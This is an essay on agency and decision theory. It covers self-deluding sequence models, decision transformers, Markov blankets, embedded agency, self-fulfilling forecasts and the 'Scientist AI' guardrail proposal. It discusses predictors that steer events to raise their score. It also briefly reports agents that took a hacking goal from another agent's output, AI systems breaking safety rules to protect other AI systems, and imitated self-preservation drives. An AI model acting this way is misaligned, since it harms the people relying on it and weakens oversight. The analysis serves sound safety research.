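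Whether such a coalition has a utility function depends on how it bargains. Suppose the bishop gets a utility of 1 from a spire and 0 from a dome, the mason gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they fail to agree. If they maximise the sum of their utilities, or any other fixed weighted sum, the coalition is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. With equal weights, it is indifferent between the spire, the dome and a coin toss between them.

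The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product of the two sides' gains instead. The spire scores 1 × 0 and the dome 0 × 1, so both score zero. The coin toss gives each side an expected utility of 0.5, for a score of 0.25, so the coalition prefers it to either design. No utility function over designs can produce this preference, because the toss's expected utility would be halfway between the utilities of the spire and the dome and so could not exceed both. The coalition's preferences therefore violate independence, even though they have no gaps.

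This way of bargaining creates its own money pump. Suppose the spire wins the toss. The spire now scores zero, while another toss that costs each side 0.01 scores 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. If the coalition bargains again after each toss, it keeps paying for new ones until the costs use up all the possible gain. It can avoid this only by sticking to the first result, even though the losing side would then prefer to bargain again.

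## What makes an output an action rather than one more prediction?

Every agent discussed so far chooses from a list of actions, but a sequence model has no such list. It learns from recorded sequences how probable each symbol is given the ones before it, and it calculates these probabilities the same way for a question a user types as for an answer it produces. To make it act, we draw the next symbol from its probabilities, add the symbol to the sequence and repeat. The sequence then contains both the model's inputs and its outputs, with nothing to distinguish them. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) traces a specific kind of false belief to this lack of distinction.

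### The expert and the two boxes

A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the correct box. A model learns from records of many such games, which show the box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew. The model predicts as well as any predictor could. It gives each box a probability of 0.5 and, given that the expert opened the left one, correctly predicts a prize.

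Now suppose the model takes the expert's place. It draws a box from its own probabilities and opens the left one. If it treats this choice as evidence, as it did the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize on left | left opened) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding a prize that is there only half the time. If the draw had gone the other way, it would have assigned probability 1 to the prize being in the right-hand box. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

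Conditioning means updating a probability on having learned that something is so. It suits the expert's choice, because the location of the prize caused that choice. The model's choice came from a random draw, so it is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and makes its value no evidence about its usual causes. If do(...) marks an intervention, then

P(prize on left | do(left opened)) = 0.5

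and the model still gives the prize and the frog equal chances until it looks inside.

The records alone are not enough to determine which calculation is right, because evaluating an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Suppose an assistant waits for the expert to pick a box and then slips the prize into it. The records would be the same, but opening the left box would now cause the prize to be there, so the model would be right to be certain of finding it. The distinction makes no difference if the model can see where the prize is, since its choice then adds no information. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical tasks are close to this case because the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

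A delusion can grow over many steps. Ortega and colleagues simulated a slot machine with five levers, of which the best pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. An imperfect expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The model knows these figures but not which lever is best. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its pull as evidence, the odds that lever 3 is best, compared with any other lever, rise by a factor of 6, because the expert pulls the best lever six times as often as any other. The lack of a payout divides the odds by only 3, so the probability that lever 3 is best rises from 0.2 to 0.33 after a failure. If the model treats its pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08.

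In two of three runs with conditioning, the model settled on a wrong lever. In one of those runs, it pulled the same lever 19 times out of 20, although the lever paid out only five times. In three runs with interventions, it tried several levers and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

In language, the hidden cause may be what a writer knows or intends. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that keeps offering cheeseburgers, even though the customer repeatedly explains that the menu is tacos. The assistant treats its own earlier sentence as evidence about the menu, as if a well-informed person had written it. Ortega and colleagues expect this effect to be small when the rest of the conversation is informative. It could get worse if developers add a model's text to later training data, because the new model would learn the old one's mistakes as facts.

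### Teaching a model which outputs are its own

Ortega and colleagues propose to remedy this by changing how the model is trained. The model chooses an action, and the task continues from that action. An expert who knows the hidden facts then shows what they would have done at the same point, and the penalty is larger the less probability the model gave to the expert's choice. The expert's choice doesn't enter the sequence, so the model cannot use it later. For observations, the penalty depends in the usual way on the probability the model gave to what happened. Since every action in the sequences is one the model chose without access to the hidden facts, the model learns that its actions carry no information about those facts.

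This method needs an expert present during training. Recordings cannot replace the expert. If the model opens the right box where the recorded expert opened the left, the recording does not show what happens next. A different recording that begins with the right box may come from a game with the prize in a different place. More recordings of the same kind do not help, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

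The treatment of actions comes from an earlier proposal, the Bayesian control rule, which Ortega and Braun (2008), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, derived for agents in unknown environments. The designer lists the candidate environments and supplies an expert policy for each. The agent gives each candidate m a weight proportional to

P(m) × P(x₁ | m, a₁) × P(x₂ | m, a₁, x₁, a₂) × ...

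where a₁, a₂ and so on are its actions and x₁, x₂ and so on are the observations that follow them. The formula includes the probability of each observation given the actions, but leaves out the probability that m's expert would have taken those actions. At each step, the agent draws a candidate at random according to the weights and does what that candidate's expert would do. With the two boxes, both weights stay at 0.5 until the agent sees what is inside.

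Ortega and Braun derived the rule by looking for the agent with the lowest average KL divergence from the expert for the true environment. This search gives the control rule if past actions count as interventions, but an agent that deludes itself if they count as ordinary data. The rule maximises no reward, but it relies on expert policies, and in Ortega and Braun's tests each of these was the policy that earned the most reward in its own environment.

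For a finite list of candidates, the agent's behaviour provably converges to that of the right expert under two conditions. First, the evidence against each wrong candidate must stay within a fixed distance of its average. Second, if two candidates make the same predictions for as long as the agent follows the right expert, their experts must also behave the same way, because otherwise the agent might never find out which expert to follow.

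Even when the rule converges, it can be slow. Suppose a reward comes only after k presses of button A in a row, or k presses of button B, and the agent doesn't know which. An agent that plans ahead presses A k times and learns the answer. An agent using the control rule has no evidence until the first reward, so it chooses between A and B at random at every press and needs on the order of 2ᵏ presses, more than 1,000 when k is 10. Ortega and Braun suggest that the agent could follow the same expert for several steps before drawing again, though this can also fail if the environment keeps changing.

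### Conditioning on success

A decision transformer is a sequence model that learns from records of behaviour and its results. To make it act, a user specifies a good result, and the model predicts the actions that go with that result. A commenter on *On Goal-Models* points out that such a system performs fairly well even though it has no utility or reward function and may be unable to report how likely it is to succeed. However, somebody has to label the results, often with a total of rewards.

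The method doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose that people in the records took a habitual action 90% of the time and succeeded with it half the time, while a rare action, taken 10% of the time, always succeeded. Then

P(habitual | success) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.82

The model still takes the habitual action 82% of the time. Its success rate rises only from 55% to 59%, when it could have been 100%. Conditioned on success, the model predicts what a successful person probably did, and most successful people in the records took the habitual action.

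Conditioning on the same success twice changes nothing, but developers can let the model act, train it on its new attempts and condition on success again. Each round halves the odds of the habitual action, which start at 9 to 1 and fall to about 0.56 to 1 after four rounds, when the model prefers the rare action. After ten rounds, it takes the habitual action less than 1% of the time. After n rounds, an action's probability is proportional to its original probability multiplied by its success rate to the power n. This is the same as choosing actions with the logarithm of the success rate as their utility and n as its scale β, although the model never stored a utility function. An action that nobody in the records took keeps a probability of zero.

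The records can also mislead the model about what causes success. Suppose the coast road to an airport is clear on half of all days. Drivers in the records listened to a traffic report. When the coast road was clear, they took it and always arrived on time. Otherwise they drove inland, a route that gets drivers there on time 60% of the time on any day. A model without the report that conditions on arriving on time takes the coast road with probability 0.63. It would do better to go inland, because the coast road gets it there on time only half the time. Ortega and colleagues explain that choosing the desired result is itself an action, and that conditioning on it produces false evidence about the hidden facts, here the traffic.

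Training the model on its own attempts corrects this error too, because the model's choices do not depend on the report. Each round multiplies the odds of the coast road by 5/6, and after three rounds the model prefers to go inland. Conditioning again on the drivers' original records would not have changed its preference for the coast.

A model conditioned on winning can also avoid the better move because it predicts its own later choices from those of weaker players. Suppose one opening move in a game leads to a junction where one turn always wins and the other always loses, and the recorded players took the winning turn only one time in ten. The other opening move wins half the time whatever happens next. If players made both opening moves equally often, the model goes to the junction with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. Yet if it did go there, conditioning on winning again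 would make it take the winning turn every time. The commenter notes that a full correction means searching through all the possible continuations, which can take a lot of computation.

### Looking for actions in the physics

In all these cases, a designer has marked some of the variables as actions. The free energy principle, the broader theory behind active inference, offers a way to identify actions without these labels. It starts from a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates a system's internal states from the external ones. Once we know the blanket's state, the internal states give no further information about the external ones. The blanket consists of sensory states, which external states influence, and active states, which internal states influence. Neither kind directly influences the states that influence it. An action is a change in an active state. For a thermostat,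 the sensor's reading is a sensory state and the heater's output is an active state, so a change in the heater's output is an action.

However, the inside can carry information about the outside even without direct contact. Suppose a person in a windowless room has a thermometer that shows each minute whether it is hot or cold outside, and is wrong one time in ten. The weather stays the same, and the person remembers the last reading. If the thermometer now shows "hot", the probability of hot weather is 0.9. If the person also remembers "hot", it is 0.99, and if they remember "cold", it is 0.5. The memory adds information about the weather beyond the current reading, although the thermometer is the only connection. Including all past readings in the blanket would solve the problem, but it would change the definition.

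In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai found that various papers give non-equivalent definitions of the blanket. They also gave counterexamples to the original proof that a system with a blanket can be read as inferring the state of its surroundings. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and Parr replied that this could be read as criticism of early, incomplete proofs rather than of the principle itself. They define a "thing" as anything whose internal states are independent of external ones given the blanket, and accept that this requires certain influences between the variables to vanish.

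Researchers dispute how often real systems meet that requirement. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) reports two standard models in which having few direct connections between the parts did not guarantee a Markov blanket. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents the defenders' view that blankets are rare in small systems but become ubiquitous in large ones. The defenders may be right about living things, which are large systems, but two small models are not enough to settle the question.

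Bruineberg and colleagues raised a more philosophical objection in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. According to the reply *The empire strikes back* (2021), they distinguish "Pearl blankets", a tool for calculating with a statistical model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be the real boundaries of things. In their view, researchers have used the credibility of Pearl blankets to support claims about Friston blankets. The reply argues that both are the same mathematical object, with Pearl blankets applied to static inference and Friston blankets to random change over time. It also argues that one can use the free energy principle as a modelling tool without claiming that blankets are real boundaries. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) argues for a continuum between the two readings. But if blankets are only a modelling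 tool, we cannot use them to identify which outputs are actions independently of the model we chose.

Even a real boundary would not be enough to make a system's influence on its surroundings an action. López-Díaz and Gershenson observe that pendulums, power grids and candles may fit the same kind of steady-state description as organisms. They ask whether the system produces and maintains its own boundary, which the mathematics of Markov blankets does not address.

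Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, consider a world made up only of a grid of variables and a rule for updating them, such as a cellular automaton. The rule determines everything that happens, which seems to leave no room for action. They first choose a set of patterns across space and time that count as entities. Roughly, an entity then acts when another entity in the set has the same surroundings but continues differently, so the surroundings alone did not determine what happened next. They also define perception, and their definition agrees with the usual one when the world consists of an agent and an environment that take turns. However, what counts as action or perception depends on the chosen set of entities. In an otherwise empty grid, a drifting pattern and a stationary one have the same surroundings but different futures, so each could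 count as acting if the set includes both.

Statistical tests for action have a similar weakness. *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions on an action A that comes between a state S and the next state S′. S must not fully determine A. A must carry information about S′ that S lacks. And the uncertainty about S′ given S and A must differ from the uncertainty about S and A given S′. This difference was close to zero for a simulated double pendulum, which has no action variable, and −0.56 for a simulated running robot. But the difference equals H(S′) − H(S) − H(A|S), where H is entropy. If S and S′ have equal entropy, it is just −H(A|S), so the third condition repeats the first. A random gust of wind that sometimes slams a door would meet all three conditions, while a thermostat whose output depends only on its state would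 fail.

### Agents that have to infer what they did

When the brain sends a command to a muscle, it also sends a copy to the areas that process sensation, which marks the output as the body's own. Ortega and colleagues mention the hypothesis that this is why people cannot tickle themselves. The agents in Torresan and colleagues' grid-world experiment had no such copy and had to infer their actions from what they observed.

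The agent infers its action from the world and not the world from its action, so it avoids the error made with the boxes. But it can make a different mistake, because the probability of a plan describes both what the agent has probably been doing and what it will do next. Suppose an agent has only two plans, "left, left" and "right, right", with equal scores, and each step goes the wrong way one time in five. It tries to step left but slips to the right. The plan "right, right" now has a probability of 0.8 because it explains the agent's position better, so the agent continues to the right as if it had meant to go there. If the agent also has the plans "right, left" and "left, right", the slip doesn't favour either direction for the next step. Torresan and colleagues gave their agents every possible sequence of moves, which avoids this problem but makes the number of plans grow exponentially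 with plan length.

### Actions that an agent can predict

An agent that can predict its own action may also be unable to evaluate the alternatives. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and cares only about money. If it reasons about itself as part of the world, it may already know that it will take the $10. To calculate the value of taking the $5 by conditioning, it then has to divide by the probability of taking the $5, which is zero, so the result is 0/0 and therefore undefined.

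Logic alone can make the agent take the wrong bill. Suppose the agent looks for proofs of what it would get for each choice. It takes the $5 if it can prove that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". The argument has four steps:

1. If there were a proof of S, the agent would find it and take the $5.
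2. S would then be true, because the agent would get $5, and logic counts any "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. The agent can work this out, so it can prove that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that of a statement, one can prove the statement itself.

So S is provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. It never tests its belief about the $10, because it never takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant considered an agent that looks for short proofs first. This works in the simple case, but when the world is harder to analyse, a misleading proof can be shorter than one that isn't misleading.

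A little uncertainty about the action removes the division by zero but may not give sensible answers. An agent that almost always turns left might turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it conditions on turning right, it would then expect to be malfunctioning, so it might avoid the right-hand path for that reason alone. Demski and Garrabrant discuss forcing the agent to try actions occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns what each one leads to. But an action can have different consequences as a policy than as a rare accident. A security guard who steals once at random might escape notice, but an employer who could read the guard's intentions would never hire someone who steals whenever it is profitable.

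An intervention avoids the 0/0 because it sets the action regardless of its probability. But it needs a model in which someone can set the action from outside, and an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no outside position. Demski and Garrabrant point out that we find the $10 problem easy because we can imagine putting a different agent in the same place. Imagining this already separates the agent from its world, which removes most of the difficulty.

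The difference between intervening and conditioning matters most when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose two robots run the same program and each must cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A robot that treats its choice as an intervention on itself alone, and gives its copy an even chance of cooperating, expects 1.5 points from cooperating and 3 from defecting. It defects, its copy does the same, and each gets 1. A robot that conditions on its choice expects its copy to make the same choice, so both cooperate and each gets 3.

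Here the robot's choice is good evidence about something it did not cause, whereas in the game with the boxes the choice was no evidence at all. The expert's choice was linked to the prize by knowledge the model lacked, while the two robots' choices are linked because both run the same program. One proposal treats an agent as fully controlling the output of an exact copy of itself, with that control falling sharply as the resemblance weakens, but Demski and Garrabrant do not know how to make this precise.

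## Can a system that only predicts end up steering the world?

A forecast can change what it forecasts. If a newspaper reports that a bank is likely to fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure. This is a self-fulfilling prediction. Forecasts can also be self-defeating, as when drivers hear that a road will be clear and crowd onto it. A forecaster can have these effects without having a goal. But a system built only to predict well might still end up choosing its forecasts for their effects.

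### Forecasts that change their own outcome

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. Let f(p) be the probability of an event after somebody announces that its probability is p. If f is continuous, there is at least one p for which f(p) = p, and a forecaster who announces that number will be right.

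Suppose a newspaper announces the probability p of a run on a bank, and the run then happens with probability

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

Announcing 0 leaves a 0.2 chance of a run, and announcing 1 raises it to 0.8. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.5.

Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". They call a model performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data that results from using it. They call it performatively optimal if no other model, used in its place, would have a lower error on the data that then results. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data from its use never gives a reason to replace it, even if another model would have a lower error once in use. In the bank example, 0.5 is stable but not optimal.

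### Why a high score can reward a false forecast

A common score for a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, which is the negative of the surprise. When forecasts don't influence the outcome, a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting its true beliefs. Scoring rules with this property are called proper, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

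For the bank, announcing 0.5 has an expected score of −0.693. Announcing about 0.83 scores about −0.665, even though the probability of a run is then only 0.70. A predictor that maximises its expected score might therefore overstate the risk and make a run more likely. It would score equally well by announcing 0.17, which lowers the probability of a run to 0.30. Either announcement improves its score by making the bank's future more predictable.

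Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide such a gain into learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means changing the world to make it easier to predict. If the probability of a run stayed at 0.5, announcing 0.83 would raise the average surprise from 0.693 to 0.979. But the announcement also affects depositors, and this lowers the average surprise to 0.665, below the original 0.693 despite the poorer fit.

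The honest forecast of 0.5 has the highest expected squared error, 0.25, while announcing either 0 or 1 has an error of 0.20. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives a more general result: a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes, so that events it calls 30% likely happen 30% of the time, and still have the highest possible error.

### Can a better scoring rule help?

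Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, looked for a rule that would give honest forecasts the highest score. They proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where only one forecast is self-consistent and a different forecast scores higher. They also showed that if f varies smoothly and randomly enough, the highest-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

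This is because a slightly false forecast loses very little accuracy. Suppose f(p) = 0.28 + 0.6p, so that the self-consistent forecast is 0.7. Announcing 0.71 instead lowers the expected logarithmic score by about 0.00004 through lost accuracy, but it also makes the more likely outcome slightly more likely, which raises the expected score by about 0.005.

When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as we like, but it must reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2, and they prove that every rule this accurate has the same defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. When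 the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

They also discuss a bank with three self-consistent forecasts, where

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The newspaper could truthfully announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run. Under the logarithmic score, the best announcement is about 97%, which leads to a run with 94% probability. A forecaster that maximises its score would therefore make a run nearly certain, even though announcing 10% would have kept the chance at 10%.

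A similar problem arises when people use forecasts to choose what to do. Suppose a regulator can try rescue plan A, which works with probability 0.6, or plan B, which works with probability 0.1, and picks the plan with the better forecast. An accurate predictor leads the regulator to choose A and has an expected score of −0.673. A predictor that gives A only a 0.05 chance leads the regulator to choose B, so its false forecast for A is never tested. Its expected score is higher, at −0.325, because B's failure is easy to predict.

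The regulator could sometimes pick a plan at random, so that every forecast had some chance of being tested, but it would then occasionally try the bad plan. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes using several predictors in zero-sum competition, where one predictor's gain is another's loss. A predictor then gains no advantage by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict.

### How steering can arise without a plan

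So far, the predictor has used knowledge of how people will react. Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) considers how a system intended only to minimise prediction error might influence events anyway. Learning strengthens whatever in the system produced accurate forecasts, including forecasts that came true because people believed them. The system can therefore come to influence events without a plan or any understanding of why its forecasts were right.

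But the outcome depends on how the system learns. Suppose the newspaper announces a probability of 0.83, observes over many similar cases that runs happen 70% of the time, and trains its predictor to match. It then announces 0.70, which leads to runs 62% of the time, and with further rounds of training the announcements move towards 0.5. Each round treats the observed rate as fixed, so it doesn't reward the predictor for causing that rate.

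Now suppose the newspaper tries several predictors and keeps the one with the best score after publication. A predictor that announces 0.6 has an expected score of −0.689, slightly better than the honest predictor's −0.693, so it wins in the long run. One that announces 0.7 then beats it, and selection continues until the newspaper announces about 0.83. This process rewards steering even if none of the predictors represents its own influence. The earlier case used the same score, but not to compare predictors by the outcomes their announcements help produce.

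According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining converges when the data change little enough in response to changes in the model and the loss function meets certain conditions. In the bank example with squared error, each retraining cuts the distance from 0.5 by 40%. But if drivers avoid a road so strongly in response to forecasts that f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of a 90% chance of a traffic jam produces jams 10% of the time, and retraining on that rate produces them 90% of the time. Retraining then never converges, and the forecasts keep alternating between 90% and 10%, although a forecast of 50% would be correct.

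A predictor may also make self-fulfilling forecasts without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* argues that believing that extremely accurate predictors exist could be enough. If a system treats its own output as coming from such a predictor, it may take the output as evidence that the event will happen. This resembles the self-delusion of the model that took its own choice of box as evidence about the prize.

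### Three predictors on the four tests

Three kinds of predictor could forecast whether the original bank will have a run. A score maximiser uses its influence to raise its score. A consistency seeker looks only for a forecast that will be correct once the newspaper has published it. A record-based predictor has learned from cases in which nobody published a forecast, and in this example runs happened in 35% of those cases.

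| Predictor | Announcement | Actual probability of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score maximiser | 0.83 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| Consistency seeker | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| Record-based predictor | 0.35 | 0.41 | −0.685 |

All three influence the bank, and the only accurate one has the lowest score. Influence alone therefore doesn't show that a predictor has a goal.

The score maximiser passes all four tests. It can fail, since announcing 0.5 would lower its score. Its belief that a run has a probability of 0.70 is separate from its goal of a high score. If it learns that depositors now react in the opposite way, so that f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, it changes its announcement to 0.5, which is now the best choice. If we draw its boundary at the announcement, publishing a number is its action, and the depositors' reaction happens outside it. But its goal is an ordinary reward, and it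 prefers a run or a calm bank only where one helps its score.

The consistency seeker has a more limited goal, like a thermostat's. If it announces 0.83 and the actual probability is 0.70, it has failed, and retraining corrects the error. It also recovers if depositors reverse their reactions as above, but not if they react as strongly as the drivers do. Its belief is its estimate of how likely a run is, and its want is for the announcement to match that estimate. Announcing a number is its own action, but it does not choose the number to produce a particular result at the bank.

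When several forecasts are self-consistent, something else must determine which one the system gives. In the bank example with three such forecasts, retraining that starts just below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and retraining that starts just above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The starting point determines whether depositors panic, although the predictor prefers neither result. If a designer added the rule "choose the self-consistent forecast with the lowest chance of a run", the complete system would have a goal for the bank.

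In this example, the record-based predictor has beliefs but no goal of its own. Its forecast of 0.35 can be wrong, as a thermometer's reading can be, but nothing in the predictor works to correct it after publication. If depositors change their behaviour, it keeps announcing 0.35. The announcement's effect on the bank plays no part in how the predictor selects it. The predictor could still produce goal-directed behaviour if its records described people pursuing goals and somebody conditioned it on success.

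### Language models and the missing loop

A language model's outputs also affect the world that supplies its data. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue in *Predictive Minds* (2023) that these outputs are actions in the sense used in active inference. A model's text appears on websites, enters other software, gives people plans to carry out and changes how they think. Some of the results can then appear in the text that developers use to train later models.

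Kulveit and colleagues thought that language models in 2023 mainly lacked a fast loop from these effects back to the model. Developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and its training data reflected few of the previous generation's effects. The researchers expected the loop to tighten through model-written text in training data, training on conversations with users, and eventually continuous learning from users' replies. They predicted that models would then learn to change the world to fit their predictions, even if nobody tried to make them more like agents.

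The bank example gives a reason to doubt that last step. If a model writes that a bank is in trouble and people repeat it, the next model will learn to expect such statements. This can spread a false belief, but as with the newspaper that retrained on observed rates, the training rewards a better fit to text that already exists, not the creation of text that is easier to predict. To reward steering, developers would have to select models by how well they predicted the data their own use had produced, or train them directly on the consequences of their outputs.

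Since then, developers have connected many models to the world more directly. Levine contrasts the first chatbots, which answered a prompt and stopped, with systems that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. Such a system receives the results of its outputs while it is still working. In a July 2026 attack on the AI website Hugging Face, hundreds of agents took their goal, hacking the site, from another AI agent's output.

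These agents are poor evidence that prediction alone produces goals, because developers now often train language models with rewards as well. According to Levine, this includes reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding tasks whose answers a computer can check. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues point out in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) that training on human ratings also rewards outputs for their effects on the people who judge them. The loop has closed partly through reward, whereas Kulveit and colleagues emphasised prediction error.

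A predictor may also acquire goals through imitation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a model trained to continue human writing may learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why AI systems sometimes break safety rules to protect other AI systems, since protecting them doesn't help with the user's task. A record-based predictor of text can therefore produce goal-directed behaviour even if its own outputs never affected its training data.

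### A predictor designed to have no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose building a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or to check the actions that AI agents propose. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the patch would cause harm.

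The 2026 paper proposes two ways to prevent the predictor from learning goals. The training data would distinguish "somebody claimed that the bank is safe" from "the bank is safe", so the predictor could treat human statements as evidence to explain instead of learning to make similar statements. Training would also be "consequence-invariant", meaning it would depend only on a fixed dataset and on the probabilities assigned beforehand. Developers could not use the results of published predictions to train the predictor or to choose which later version to keep. This would rule out the selection process that led the newspaper to announce 0.83.

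A predictor can influence a result even if it has no interest in it. The 2025 proposal would restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the bank, the correct answer is a 0.35 probability of a run. But if the newspaper publishes this number, the probability rises to 0.41, so the answer is correct only if nobody reads it.

The 2026 design adds a guardrail that withholds an answer if publishing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. An event's log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it happens to the probability that it doesn't. Publishing the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would raise the log-odds of a run from −0.62 to 0, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 would withhold it. Withholding the forecast protects the depositors only if silence has no effect. If they knew that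 the newspaper withheld only alarming forecasts, they might withdraw their money when it published none.

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so its designers also need to show that those estimates are unlikely to be dangerously wrong. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Such predictors should be rare among possible predictors, and consequence-invariant training does not directly reward finding them. If harm required 20 independent errors, each with a probability of 0.1, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰.

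The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent, since a single false belief, for example that a certain chemical is harmless, could produce all 20 errors at once. Bengio and colleagues assume that dangerous patterns are sparse and argue that this is plausible, but the theorem cannot establish it for a system that nobody has built. They also list requirements for the process that separates claims from facts but don't provide a finished algorithm. The bound does not cover misuse or honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It measures danger by what one could infer from the available data, so it could miss hazards that are absent from the data.

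Even a predictor that meets every requirement can become part of an agent. Suppose it estimates that one plan would make a company profitable with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.4, and a short program always carries out the plan with the higher number. The combined system maximises the probability of profit, although the predictor has no preference between the plans. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and want any such agency to be in explicit code that people can inspect and the guardrail can restrict. *AI Safety* likewise treats the predictor as one of several safeguards, along with independent verification and controls on the whole system.

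## Can a system's goal be identified from outside?

If a short program always carries out the more profitable of two plans, anyone can read its goal in the code. With animals and trained neural networks, an observer often has only their behaviour as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that behaviour can be enough, because we are justified in saying that a system has a goal when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

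Dennett called the ways of predicting a system's behavior "stances". From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's parts. From the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and predict that it will act on its beliefs and desires.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses when the intentional stance is worth taking. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is below the setting" and "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge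 list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. But someone can use the short description to predict particular moves only if they can work out which moves win.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, which maps its past observations and actions to its next action, or as an agent, which usually takes the best action for some utility function. Each kind of description covers many candidates. Let D be the average probability that the device candidates gave to the observed behaviour, and A the average for the agent candidates, with each candidate weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. For an observer who starts out undecided,

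P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

They tested this on a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. The device candidates chose each move from the previous move and the type of cell ahead. Each agent candidate had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the surprise of each path in nats, where a lower number means a better description.

| Path | Surprise as a device | Surprise as an agent |
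|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning at every wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct path favours the agent description by about 940 to 1. The slow path to the blue balloon also favours it, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident.

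The result depends on which candidates the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The model of an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than the model of a device (a surprise of 92.1 versus 64.5). When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the surprise fell to 30.3. The circling triangle counts as a device partly because none of the four goals rewards running in circles.

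The result also depends on which devices are on the list. If the list includes every possible computer program, some of them will contain a goal and a general planning routine. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer by at most the length of that routine, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour the agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a program takes to run, which makes such devices less plausible.

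### Would the system change its policy?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly can stop the water as well as a valve can, but it would not adapt to a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues object that a comparison based only on what a system actually does could mistake the rock for an agent.

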